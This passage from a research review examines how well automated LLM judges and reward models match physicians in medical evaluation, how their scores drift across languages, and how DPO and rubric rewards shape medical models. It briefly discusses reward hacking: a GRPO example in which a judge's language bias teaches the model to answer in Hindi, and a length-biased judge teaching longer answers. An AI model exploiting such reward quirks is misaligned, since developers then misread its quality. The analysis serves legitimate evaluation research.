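One plausible explanation is that physicians can agree on how to answer an open medical question, for example by saying that the evidence is unsettled. But if a parent does not give the child's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a six-year-old. Part of the effect could also come from the criteria. Criteria about seeking context had the highest dispute rate of any group, 30.0%, and physicians may differ on how many questions a chatbot should ask before it gives advice. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but it is one of the few causes a developer can address, for instance by telling raters to write down any assumption they make about the patient.

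Physicians' judgments also vary in ordinary diagnosis. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached the reference diagnosis for 75.3% of breast biopsies, but for only 48% of those with borderline abnormalities. In another, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis 53% of the time. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement in HealthBench comes from differences between physicians and how much from each physician's own inconsistency.

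### Automated judges against clinicians

GPT-4.1's marks on HealthBench reach a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. The F1 score for a label such as "met" combines how often the physicians agree when the judge says "met" with how often the judge says "met" when the physicians do. Macro F1 averages the scores for "met" and "not met" with equal weight. The equal weighting matters because a judge that always said "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. Physicians compared with each other score between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation, so GPT-4.1 falls within the human range.

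For graded scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares how much the answers differ with how much the raters differ about the same answer. Bedi and colleagues used this form:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_{\text{answers}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{answers}}}$$

Here MS_answers measures the spread of the answers' average scores, and MS_error measures the disagreement that remains after allowing for how generous each rater is overall. If MS_answers is 2 and MS_error is 1, the ICC is 0.5. Raters who differ only in generosity therefore have an ICC of 1.

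Bedi and colleagues developed MedHELM, a collection of 35 tests of medical tasks. A jury of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) scores the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. To check the jury's scores, 20 clinicians scored subsets of 56 answers. Agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between one clinician and another. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury can score answers in place of clinicians.

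The evidence for the jury is weak. It comes from so few answers that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.10 to 0.69. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar an answer is to a reference text, reached 0.44 without any medical judgement. On notes summarising a consultation, the jury reached only 0.31, below both the clinicians (0.46) and a simple count of overlapping words (0.45).

The comparison also favoured the jury. Bedi and colleagues compared the jury with the clinicians' average score, but compared clinicians with each other one to one. An average is easier to agree with because individual quirks partly cancel out. Given the agreement they measured between single clinicians, another clinician compared with the average of two colleagues should reach an ICC of about 0.50, so the jury, at 0.47, did no better than a clinician would.

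Another way to test a judge is to have it choose between two answers, as it would when labelling training data. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,026 questions about medical images, covering 13 organ systems, with two answers to each. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six dimensions, including accuracy and relevance. Of the 32 models tested, OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, 68.9% of the time. Medical models scored between 51% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they are a reason not to assume that medical training makes a model a good judge of medical answers. The doctors may not have been ideal judges either, since they were general practitioners judging eye scans and other specialist images.

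Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested newer models as judges. They collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given in seven earlier studies and asked the models to score the same answers using the published rubrics. The table shows how often two physicians agreed with each other on each of five tasks, and how often the best of three leading models agreed with the physicians.

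| Task | Physicians with each other | Best model with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult diagnoses from *NEJM* case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions about managing a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency cases from a Boston hospital | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Teaching cases from *NEJM* Healer | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases, with a 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

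The last column makes the judges look better than they would in practice, because a developer would have to collect physicians' scores first to learn which model is best for a task. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with the physicians only 28% to 30% of the time. No model was consistently strict or lenient. Claude was the harshest of the three on the case conferences, but it scored the emergency cases more generously than the physicians did.

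A few physician scores can substantially improve an automated judge. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model on between 2 and 46 cases per task, and its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points. On three of the five tasks, it matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians. Putting scored examples in the prompt instead did not work reliably. Because fine-tuning teaches the judge to imitate one particular panel, a hospital could use it to adapt a judge to its own doctors, but the judge would also learn their mistakes. Buckley and colleagues describe a borderline verdict in which their judge may have copied a lenient grader.

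In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that automated judges' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong where researchers had checked it, but varied substantially between tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) compares five judges with clinicians. Even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. The paper recommends checking a judge separately on every criterion.

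Combining judges cannot remove an error that they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and four automated judges rated whether answers expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty. All four automated judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The test covered only 50 items, and the kappa between the clinicians was 0.47, so the stricter one was not necessarily right. But a judge that accepts overconfident answers would be a poor choice for questions with missing context, where physicians disagree most.

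### What matching the physicians proves

Researchers usually claim that an automated judge agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. This standard is demanding only when physicians agree closely, because very different judges can meet it when they don't.

Suppose physicians compare 100 pairs of answers. On 60 pairs the better answer is obvious and every physician picks it. The other 40 are so hard that each physician effectively chooses at random. Two physicians will agree on all the easy pairs and about half of the hard ones, or about 80% overall. Now consider three automated judges that all get the easy pairs right. On the hard pairs, the first always picks the better answer, the second guesses and the third always picks the longer answer. Each will agree with any one physician about 80% of the time, because the physicians' choices on the hard pairs are random.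 But a developer would want to avoid training a model on the third judge's verdicts, because the model would learn to write longer answers. A mistake that hardly matters when a judge ranks finished models can matter a great deal when its verdicts are used for training.

One reply is that no better standard exists. Nobody knows what would have happened to a patient who received the other answer, and no program can check a medical answer the way a compiler checks code. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the grader's score of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among physicians, which limits the score of any grader. A judge cannot consistently match people who contradict each other, but this limit depends on the task and the rubric. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), individual physicians reached a macro F1 of 0.904 against their colleagues,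 and the automated grader reached 0.930 against the physicians' majority. Even there, physicians agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.69, and the paper warns against taking the grader's higher scores at the evidence stages to mean that it grades better than physicians.

Adding raters also helps when their errors are independent. If each physician is right 82% of the time, as estimated from Lyu and colleagues' data, a majority of three is right about 91% of the time. Adding raters helps far less with errors that physicians share.

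Some questions have a standard outside the raters' opinions. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 55 decision trees in American cancer guidelines. Language models wrote each patient's history to fit a path through a tree, and the correct answer was the treatment or other step at the end of that path. Developers could test a judge similarly by checking whether it prefers an answer that follows the guideline to one that departs from it, or whether it detects a planted error. Guidelines are themselves expert consensus, and they don't cover how to calm a frightened parent. But these tests would identify a judge that simply prefers long answers, provided the wrong answers were sometimes the longer ones.

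An automated judge that agrees perfectly with physicians will still reward the wrong thing if their rubric does. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult diagnostic cases that normally run to more than 1,000. The correct diagnosis was among its ten suggestions in 42% of cases, but came first in only 12%. Many studies use lenient scoring that gives credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list. Buckley and colleagues suspect that some rubrics reward good guesses over clinical reasoning.

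### The successor to HealthBench

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' own conversations with a chatbot. At least three physicians adjudicated every example over three phases of review, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians. That should make its standards more reliable than ratings from two physicians who never discussed the case, though adjudication can also hide a reasonable minority view.

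The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on the new test, even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. The usual case for preference feedback assumes that people can recognise the best answer even if they can't write it, and this may still be true of physicians. It is less clear whether they can improve that answer by editing it. On the original HealthBench, doctors improved the answers of models from September 2024, but by April 2025 unedited answers from the newest models outscored doctors. If HealthBench does favour exhaustive answers, as Bedi and colleagues argue, doctors may score lower partly because they write briefly. A doctor who removed unnecessary advice from an answer could then lower its score while making it more useful.

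## Tests of automated judges across languages

An automated judge that agrees with physicians in English may still misjudge answers written in Hausa. Few clinicians read Hausa well enough to check its verdicts, so researchers usually translate the same prompts and answers into many languages and have one judge assess every version. The content is meant to stay the same, so a consistent change in the verdicts must come from the language or the translation.

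In an example from *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged two descriptions of a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. One description mentioned an inscription that was not there. The judge picked the accurate description in English, but in French it picked the one with the invented inscription and gave that detail as a reason.

### Choosing between two answers

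Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built *M-REWARDBENCH* from RewardBench, a standard English test for reward models. They translated almost 2,900 preference pairs with Google Translate to cover 23 languages, then had people check the translations and filter out bad items. The pairs cover ordinary chat, deliberately hard chat, safety and reasoning. The test measures pairwise accuracy, which is how often a judge prefers the answer marked as chosen.

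Every model did worse on the multilingual test than on the English one. Prompted language models lost about 3 points on average, while trained reward models and models trained with DPO lost more than 8. On ordinary chat, one reward model lost almost 21 points and GPT-4 Turbo lost less than 2. The ten best models lost a little under 6 points on hard chat items (5.96 in the paper's text, 5.60 in its table) and about 2 on reasoning, perhaps because code and numbers change little in translation.

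Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argued in *MM-EVAL* that machine-translating a whole benchmark leaves traces that could bias a judge. Their main test has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, including Swahili and Basque. Some items, such as answers corrupted with stray words from another language and questions about rhymes, have no equivalent in a translated benchmark. Twelve judges averaged 68.9% accuracy. Accuracy was lower in low-resource languages than in English, by 12.8% on the linguistic questions and 18.4% on safety.

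In mathematics, by contrast, judges did better in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think this is because the model that generated the wrong solutions wrote less convincing ones in those languages. A judge's accuracy therefore depends partly on how convincing the wrong answers are.

Son and colleagues also built a parallel test in 122 languages, with 50 items in each. The good answer is a reading exercise, and the bad one mixes a passage, question and choices from different exercises. In languages with less data, good answers scored lower and bad answers scored higher, closer to the middle of the scale. Prometheus 2, an open model trained as a judge, gave one exercise 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, where it judged the question unrelated to the passage. It gave a mixed exercise 1 in English but 5 in Amharic.

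To measure this drift, they defined a language consistency index:

$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

Here N is the number of languages and ΔS_i is the gap between the average scores of good and bad answers in language i. If the gaps in three languages are 4, 3 and 2 points, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3 = 0.75. Proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open ones rarely exceeded 0.6. The index does not detect a judge that raises every score in one language by the same amount, because the gaps stay the same and the index can still be 1.

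### Judging one answer at a time

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges one answer at a time and asked whether it was correct, or what grade it deserved from 1 to 5. They tested five models on five tasks in a total of 25 languages. They treated each language as a separate rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but the figures in their main table average 0.24 for right-or-wrong verdicts and 0.17 for grades.

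Larger models were not reliably more consistent, with no steady trend across versions of Qwen-2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, did no better overall than general models.

These kappas are hard to interpret because every answer in the test was correct. On question answering, GPT-3.5 called 97.7% of the answers correct, so its verdicts in two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 implies that they matched about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on summaries, but it called only 66% of them correct, which implies that its verdicts matched only 79% of the time. GPT-4o's result is more worrying for a developer despite the higher kappa, because a summary that passed in one language often failed in another.

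Fu and Liu's test included no wrong answers, so a judge that approved everything would have looked perfectly accurate. They therefore could not find out whether judges are too generous in some languages.

### Higher scores for the same bad answers

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested this with rejected answers from M-RewardBench, about 100 per category in each of the 23 languages. Four language models, prompted to give a grade from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored every version.

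All eight judges gave significantly different scores to different languages, and they largely agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest. The prompted judges' grades averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models' average score was lowest in English.

Zhou and colleagues compared these averages with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. For reward models, the Spearman correlation was −0.81 on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), so languages with less text online generally received higher scores.

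Scores may depend on a language's script as well as on how much text it has online. The five languages that reward models scored highest (Greek, Hebrew, Arabic, Hindi and Ukrainian) all use scripts other than the Latin alphabet. Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet, came near the bottom although it has much less text online than English. Hausa is now mostly written in the Latin alphabet too, so its scores may not be inflated as much as Hindi's.

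Differences between languages matter most when a developer accepts every answer above a fixed score. Zhou and colleagues set this threshold at the median score across all languages. On hard chat items, the share of answers that reward models scored above the threshold differed by 43 percentage points between the most and least favoured languages. On safety items, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B scored 23% of the answers labelled as rejected above the threshold in English and 67% in Ukrainian.

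In one safety prompt, the user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The chosen answer challenges the premise and the rejected one accepts it. The Skywork model ranked the answers correctly in both languages, but it scored the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A threshold of zero would therefore block the rejected answer in English but allow it in Ukrainian. Zhou and colleagues do not state the threshold they used for this example, but it was probably stricter than the median, because the model's median score on safety items was about −22 in English and −13 in Hindi.

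The paper's summary slightly oversimplifies by contrasting the 43-point gap with pairwise accuracy above 90%. The four reward models' average accuracy on chat and safety items ranged from 83% to 91%, and the paper gives no accuracy by language for the hard chat items where the gap was largest. The main point still holds, because even among results with accuracy above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 points.

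Two newer judges showed the same pattern, with a gap of 14 to 20 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 30 to 33 points for Qwen3-32B. The size of the problem in current judges is uncertain because both models, which Zhou and colleagues call frontier models, were well behind the best models of mid-2026.

### Why pairwise accuracy misses the shift

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose a reward model scores two English answers about a child's fever at 2 and −1, and scores the same answers 3.5 points higher in Hindi, at 5.5 and 2.5. The better answer leads by 3 points in both languages, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 95% chance of being preferred in both. But if an answer must score above zero to pass, the worse answer fails in English and passes in Hindi.

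Reward models can have this fault because their training fits only the gap between the two scores in a pair. Both answers are usually in the same language, so nothing directly pushes the model to put Hindi and English scores on the same scale. This explains how a shift could survive training, but not why it favours languages with less text. It also doesn't explain the shift in prompted judges, which can grade without training on preference pairs.

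The damage depends on how a developer uses the scores. A constant upward shift in Hindi scores does no harm if the judge only picks the better of two Hindi answers for DPO. It does harm a safety filter that uses one threshold for all languages, and it harms the selection of training data, because a rule that keeps every answer above a certain score will keep more bad answers in Hindi than in English. A company that compares its chatbot's average score across languages could conclude that the Hindi version is fine when it is worse.

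In reinforcement learning, the risk from a judge's language bias depends on whether the model can choose its language. GRPO compares several answers to one prompt, so a constant bonus cancels if they are all in the same language. Suppose instead that two answers are in English and two in Hindi, with identical content, and the judge scores the Hindi ones a point higher. The normalised rewards are −1, −1, +1 and +1, and training makes the model more likely to answer in Hindi. Zhou and colleagues warn about this kind of reward hacking but did not train a model to test for it. Their main tests also kept the prompt and answer in the same language, so those tests don't show whether a Hindi answer to an English prompt would get the same bonus.

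### Inflation or drift to the middle

Zhou and colleagues found that automated judges inflate the scores of bad answers in lower-resource languages, and so did Son and colleagues. Only Son and colleagues report scores for good answers, which were lower in those languages. The averages that Zhou and colleagues report cover only rejected answers, so they don't contradict this finding.

Zhou and colleagues' other results fit a drift to the middle better than a constant bonus. A constant bonus would leave pairwise accuracy unchanged, but the Skywork model's accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99% in English to 83% in Hindi and 74% in Hebrew. Scores also varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi. We would expect both results if the scores of good and bad answers moved closer together, although random errors in the weaker languages could also lower accuracy.

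The conflict may not be fully resolved, because the bad answers differed so much. Those in Son and colleagues' test were incoherent, whereas many of the rejected answers in M-RewardBench are plausible. Zhou and colleagues also had to score the chosen answers to calculate accuracy, so the average scores for those answers in each language would help settle the question.

If a judge scores every answer in one language 3 points too high, a developer can fix this by subtracting 3 points. If the judge instead gives good and bad answers closer scores, it is worse at telling them apart, and subtraction cannot restore the lost information. A strict threshold would then also reject good answers in the languages where they are already scarce.

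### Uncertainty as a possible cause

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge applies lower standards in a language it handles less well. To test this, they measured the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model's base language model assigns to each whole answer. Higher values mean less probable answers. For one reward model, the average was 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English for the same content.

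Averaged over all four reward models, scores were higher for languages with more surprising text, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. The correlation was weaker for individual reward models, between 0.35 and 0.67, and the lowest value was not statistically significant.

The result also depends on using total surprise rather than surprise per token, which was almost the same in Hebrew (34.0) and English (33.5). Zhou and colleagues argue that the total is the better measure because the program that divides text into tokens cuts unfamiliar languages into more pieces, so averaging per token hides the difference. Other measures support them. For two prompted judges, they sampled five verdicts with explanations for each answer and measured how much these differed in meaning. Languages with more variation tended to have higher scores, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68.

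But uncertainty does not fully explain the scores. In 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and category, knowing the language still improved the prediction of scores after accounting for surprise. If uncertainty alone raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. They generally did on safety and reasoning items, but three of the four reward models tended to give them lower scores on both kinds of chat.

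All of this evidence is correlational. Languages with little text also differ from English in script, tokenisation and translation quality, and 23 languages are too few to separate these causes. A more direct test would be to train the same model on more Hindi text and check whether its Hindi scores fall.

### Repairs

The simplest correction is to subtract each language's average shift from its scores, which has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each language. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the average gap in acceptance rates fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because they tested the corrections on the same answers they used to calculate them. The remaining gap is partly due to scores being more spread out in some languages than in others. Particular answers also scored differently in particular languages, which accounted for 18.8% of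 the variation in the corrected scores and can't be removed by a single correction per language.

The averages used to calculate the correction must come from answers of equal quality in every language. If they come from a chatbot's ordinary output, and its Hausa answers really are worse, the correction will hide the difference.

Separate thresholds also fail when people mix languages. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of these prompts as English. The English threshold was lower because English answers score lower, so 75% of the mixed prompts passed it instead of the intended 50%. Someone could exploit this, but a parent who mixes Hausa and English in an ordinary message could cause the same error.

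*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a statistical correction that needs no human labels. On M-RewardBench items in seven languages, the correction raised agreement between the languages' rankings of five evaluators from 0.430 to 0.900, where 1 means the ranking is the same in every language. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) corrects rewards during training, where the reward depends on an answer's similarity to a reference text. Even translations of the same text received different similarity scores depending on the language pair, so the method adjusts each score using measurements made in advance for that pair.

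Another approach, which Fu and Liu tested with three open models, is to take a majority vote of several judges. The vote was usually more consistent than the least consistent model, but it beat the most consistent one in only two of ten comparisons. Voting is therefore a reasonable precaution for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, present the self-evolving multilingual judge, which uses disagreement between languages as a sign that it should reconsider. A model translates an item into several other languages and judges each version separately, giving reasons. The program scores agreement as the share of language pairs with the same verdict. If four versions split three to one, three of the six pairs agree and the score is 0.5. If the score is below 0.8, the model receives all the verdicts and reasons and judges again, for up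 to three rounds. With four versions, only a unanimous verdict reaches 0.8.

A small Qwen model's accuracy as a judge rose from 67.0% to 72.9% on a test of common-sense reasoning, and its agreement between languages (kappa) rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Half of the items in these tests were wrong answers, so the judge could not appear consistent by approving everything. Stronger judges also improved, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a causal reasoning test rising from 85.5% to 88.6%. On that test, the Qwen judge gained more in low- and medium-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

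After three rounds, agreement between languages continued to rise but accuracy started to fall. The judge became more consistent partly because some of its correct verdicts changed to wrong ones, which is a good reason not to use consistency as the only target. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every answer needs several translations and judgements. Fu and Lu tested only right-or-wrong verdicts, so their results don't show whether the method reduces the inflated scores that Zhou and colleagues found.

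### Judges that read images as well as text

Laskar and colleagues tested 22 models on more than 60,000 preference pairs in 25 languages. Their tests also included images. They added Kazakh because they consider none of the languages in M-RewardBench to be low-resource.

On general image questions, GPT-5 was almost equally accurate in English (81.7%) and Kazakh (80.6%), but most models did worst in Kazakh. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, averaged 68.8% over all languages but only 62.0% in Kazakh. GPT-5's result is encouraging, but it measures pairwise accuracy, so GPT-5 could still score Kazakh answers too generously.

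Laskar and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a separate set of translated preference pairs. The fine-tuned model was 10 points more accurate on the image questions than the original model prompted to explain its choices.

They also tested how much the translator matters. When they replaced Gemini 3 Pro, the translator in their main test, with a much weaker one, the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-32B as a judge fell from 68.8% to 58.1%. The ranking of the Qwen models did not change, so a translated benchmark can still show which judge is better. But the 10.7-point drop is larger than the 6.8-point gap between Kazakh and the average, so worse translations could explain part of the Kazakh result.

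### Translated tests and missing languages

The same doubt applies to Zhou and colleagues' results. They describe the M-RewardBench items as professional human translations, but Gureja and colleagues produced them with Google Translate, then checked and filtered the output. If translation removed faults from some of the bad answers, those answers would deserve higher scores, which could explain some of the difference between English and the other languages. Translation would explain the differences among those other languages only if it removed more faults in some than in others.

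The tests also provide little evidence about truly low-resource languages. None of the 23 languages that Zhou and colleagues studied is in the lowest resource class, and their "lower-resource" languages are ones such as Greek and Ukrainian. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviewed 33 papers and found only 8 in which low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages tested. Son and colleagues' parallel test covers far more languages but uses one simple task.

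Newer studies address parts of the problem. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tests judges on professionally translated exam questions in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. *BabelJudge* (2026) deliberately damages a reference answer from a multilingual collection, so the original is known to be better and nobody has to label the pair. This method would suit Hausa medical answers, provided someone has already written good ones. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes when writing Hausa.

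## Training experiments in medicine

In a training experiment, researchers train copies of one model on different feedback and compare the answers the copies then write, whereas tests of automated judges use answers that already exist. If the copies differ only in their training, any difference in results comes from the feedback or from chance variation between runs. In medicine, however, another automated judge usually scores the new answers.

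### One preference for a whole answer

A radiologist may prefer one report on a chest X-ray to another only because it places a shadow in the left lung rather than the right. DPO uses this preference only to make the first report as a whole more probable relative to the second. Its margin adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens with equal weight.

Suppose two 100-token reports differ in wording throughout, but only the word "left" or "right" determines which is correct. If training raises the log-ratio of each of the other 99 tokens in the chosen report by 0.05, their sum rises by 4.95. To get the same effect from the decisive word alone, training would have to make it about 140 times as probable. The model can therefore reduce the loss more easily by copying the chosen report's style than by learning to find the shadow.

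Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues found signs of this in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text. They gave the same correct radiology reports to three models, each trained by a different method from the same starting point, and recorded which method had most increased the probability of the medical words in each report. DPO raised it most on only 14% of reports, compared with a third under an even split. For the non-medical words, DPO ranked first more often than either other method.

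The way developers build medical preference pairs makes the problem worse. Because expert preferences are expensive, they often use a professional's reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured than the model's. When researchers trained a model on such pairs with DPO, it copied the length of the references and got better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but its medical accuracy stopped improving.

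FIRE-MPO starts from an answer written by the model being trained. If the answer contains a medical error, a second language model replaces only the wrong words, using the reference. The edited version becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. If the answer is correct, the second model inserts a plausible error to make the rejected version. The two versions therefore share a style, and the loss counts only the tokens that differ.

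FIRE-MPO also reuses each pair with noise over the part of the image that shows the lesion, and with the preference reversed. This penalises the model for stating a correct finding that it could not have seen. The idea is similar to a grounded edit. But both answers in the pair state a definite finding, so the model learns to prefer the wrong one when it should say that the image does not show enough.

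On HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, the average score over three datasets rose from 61.2 to 64.5 with DPO and to 69.7 with FIRE-MPO. An earlier method that also rewards only the differing words reached 68.2, so most of FIRE-MPO's advantage over DPO may come from rewarding only those words. On a general Qwen model, DPO lowered the average slightly, from 63.2 to 62.7, while FIRE-MPO raised it to 67.4.

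Another test measured the effects of the preference pairs and the loss separately. On SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, DPO scored 62.0 with reference answers as the preferred answers and 64.3 with minimally edited pairs. Changing only the loss gave 63.8, and changing both gave 68.1. A hospital group that uses ordinary DPO might therefore improve its model by asking clinicians to lightly edit the model's answers instead of writing their own.

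Light edits risk causing likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues traced to pairs of answers that the model represents similarly. FIRE-MPO includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point at every token. Without the penalty, the score for writing X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4. The drop suggests the penalty is essential, but other differences between FIRE-MPO and a rival method, Mask-DPO, may explain part of it, because the scores reported for training without the penalty are identical to those reported for Mask-DPO.

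### A wider margin without more knowledge

A preference pair may fail to teach a fact even when it isolates the right one. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters, about a seventieth the size of the usual open medical models. They fine-tuned it on exam questions and then applied DPO, with the correct option as the chosen answer and each wrong option as a rejected one.

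DPO widened the average gap in log-probability between correct and wrong options from 0.10 to 0.54, so a correct option went from being about 1.1 times as probable as a wrong one to about 1.7 times. Average accuracy on four medical tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

Accuracy depends only on which option ranks first. If the correct option already leads, extending its lead widens the average gap without changing the score. The score also stays the same when the correct option starts far behind and only partly catches up. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make but did not supply missing knowledge. On MedQA, which uses long patient histories in the style of the American licensing exam, the model scored 28.1%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

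Preference training might improve accuracy more in a larger model, because it has more knowledge to draw on. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat a growing margin as evidence of better medical answers.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

Exam questions and X-ray reports come with reference answers. A parent's question about a fever usually doesn't, and many recent experiments use rubrics to fill that gap. During training, a verifier, which is the model or program that decides whether an answer meets a criterion, checks each new answer against the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as:

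$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the verifier labels the criterion as true of the answer and 0 if not. Weights are positive for desired features and negative for faults. The answer earns credit for each desired feature it has and each fault it avoids.

For the question about starting metformin, a rubric might give 5 points for asking about kidney function and 3 for mentioning stomach side effects, with a weight of −4 for telling the patient to start at once. An answer that asks about kidney function, omits the side effects and does not tell the patient to start at once gets 5 points for asking and 4 for avoiding the negative item, so it scores 9/12. The same answer would score 5/12 if it also told the patient to start at once.

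HealthBench divides the net points by the positive points alone. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for training and sets any negative result to zero. The two metformin answers would then score 5/8 and 1/8 instead of 9/12 and 5/12, but GRPO normalises the rewards for each prompt, so both formulas usually give the same training signal.

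The exception is an answer that earns no points and contains the fault. It would score −4/8, which becomes zero, the same score as an empty answer. The first formula gives the empty answer 4/12 and the harmful one zero, so training with it can still push the model away from the harmful answer.

Both formulas let strengths make up for a failure. *RGPO* (Hsu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies a model's scores for coverage, factual accuracy and lack of repetition, and ranks several chains of reasoning by the product. Suppose one answer scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and another scores 0.6 on each. Averaging would rank the first higher (0.67 to 0.60) although it is mostly inaccurate, while multiplying ranks the second higher (0.22 to 0.16). Multiplication would not suit a rubric of a dozen yes-or-no criteria, however, because one unmet criterion would reduce the reward to zero.

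### ClinAlign and the failure of imitation

Before developing ClinAlign, Lyu and colleagues tried a simpler method, which was to train a model to imitate good answers. They gave GPT-5.1 the physicians' rubric and ideal answer for each of 3,000 HealthBench questions and had it write three answers to each. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 9,000 answers. Its score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement.

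Ye and colleagues got a worse result when they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench's ideal answers. Its score on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult questions, fell from 19.9% to almost zero. They suggest this happened because the examples lacked written reasoning. The brevity of physicians' answers may also have contributed. Both experiments suggest that copying good answers is a poor way for a model to learn what makes them good, though neither shows that imitation must fail.

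ClinAlign instead trains on criteria, using the 7,034 medical comparisons that physicians had relabelled. GPT-5.1 received each question, both answers and the physicians' preference, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician marked errors, unclear wording and missing checks. A second physician audited the changes, and if the two disagreed, the rubric went through another round. About three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds. The 632 hours of labelling and revision, shared among 111 physicians, cost about $15,000, or a little over $2 per rubric.

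That is cheap for one rubric, but every new question would need another. Lyu and colleagues therefore looked for advice that recurred across the rubrics. With physicians, they sorted the criteria by four features of the situation:

- urgency, from routine to emergency
- uncertainty, including whether a question to the user could resolve it or only an examination could
- the user's expertise, lay or professional
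- the task, with 21 types such as medication safety or interpreting test results

They then grouped similar criteria and condensed them into 119 principles. One principle covers serious cases where only an examination or test could answer the question. It requires the model to state its limits, avoid giving a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

GPT-5.1 classifies each new question, retrieves the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric for that question. A principle about asking for missing details can capture the general lesson of the doctor's metformin correction.

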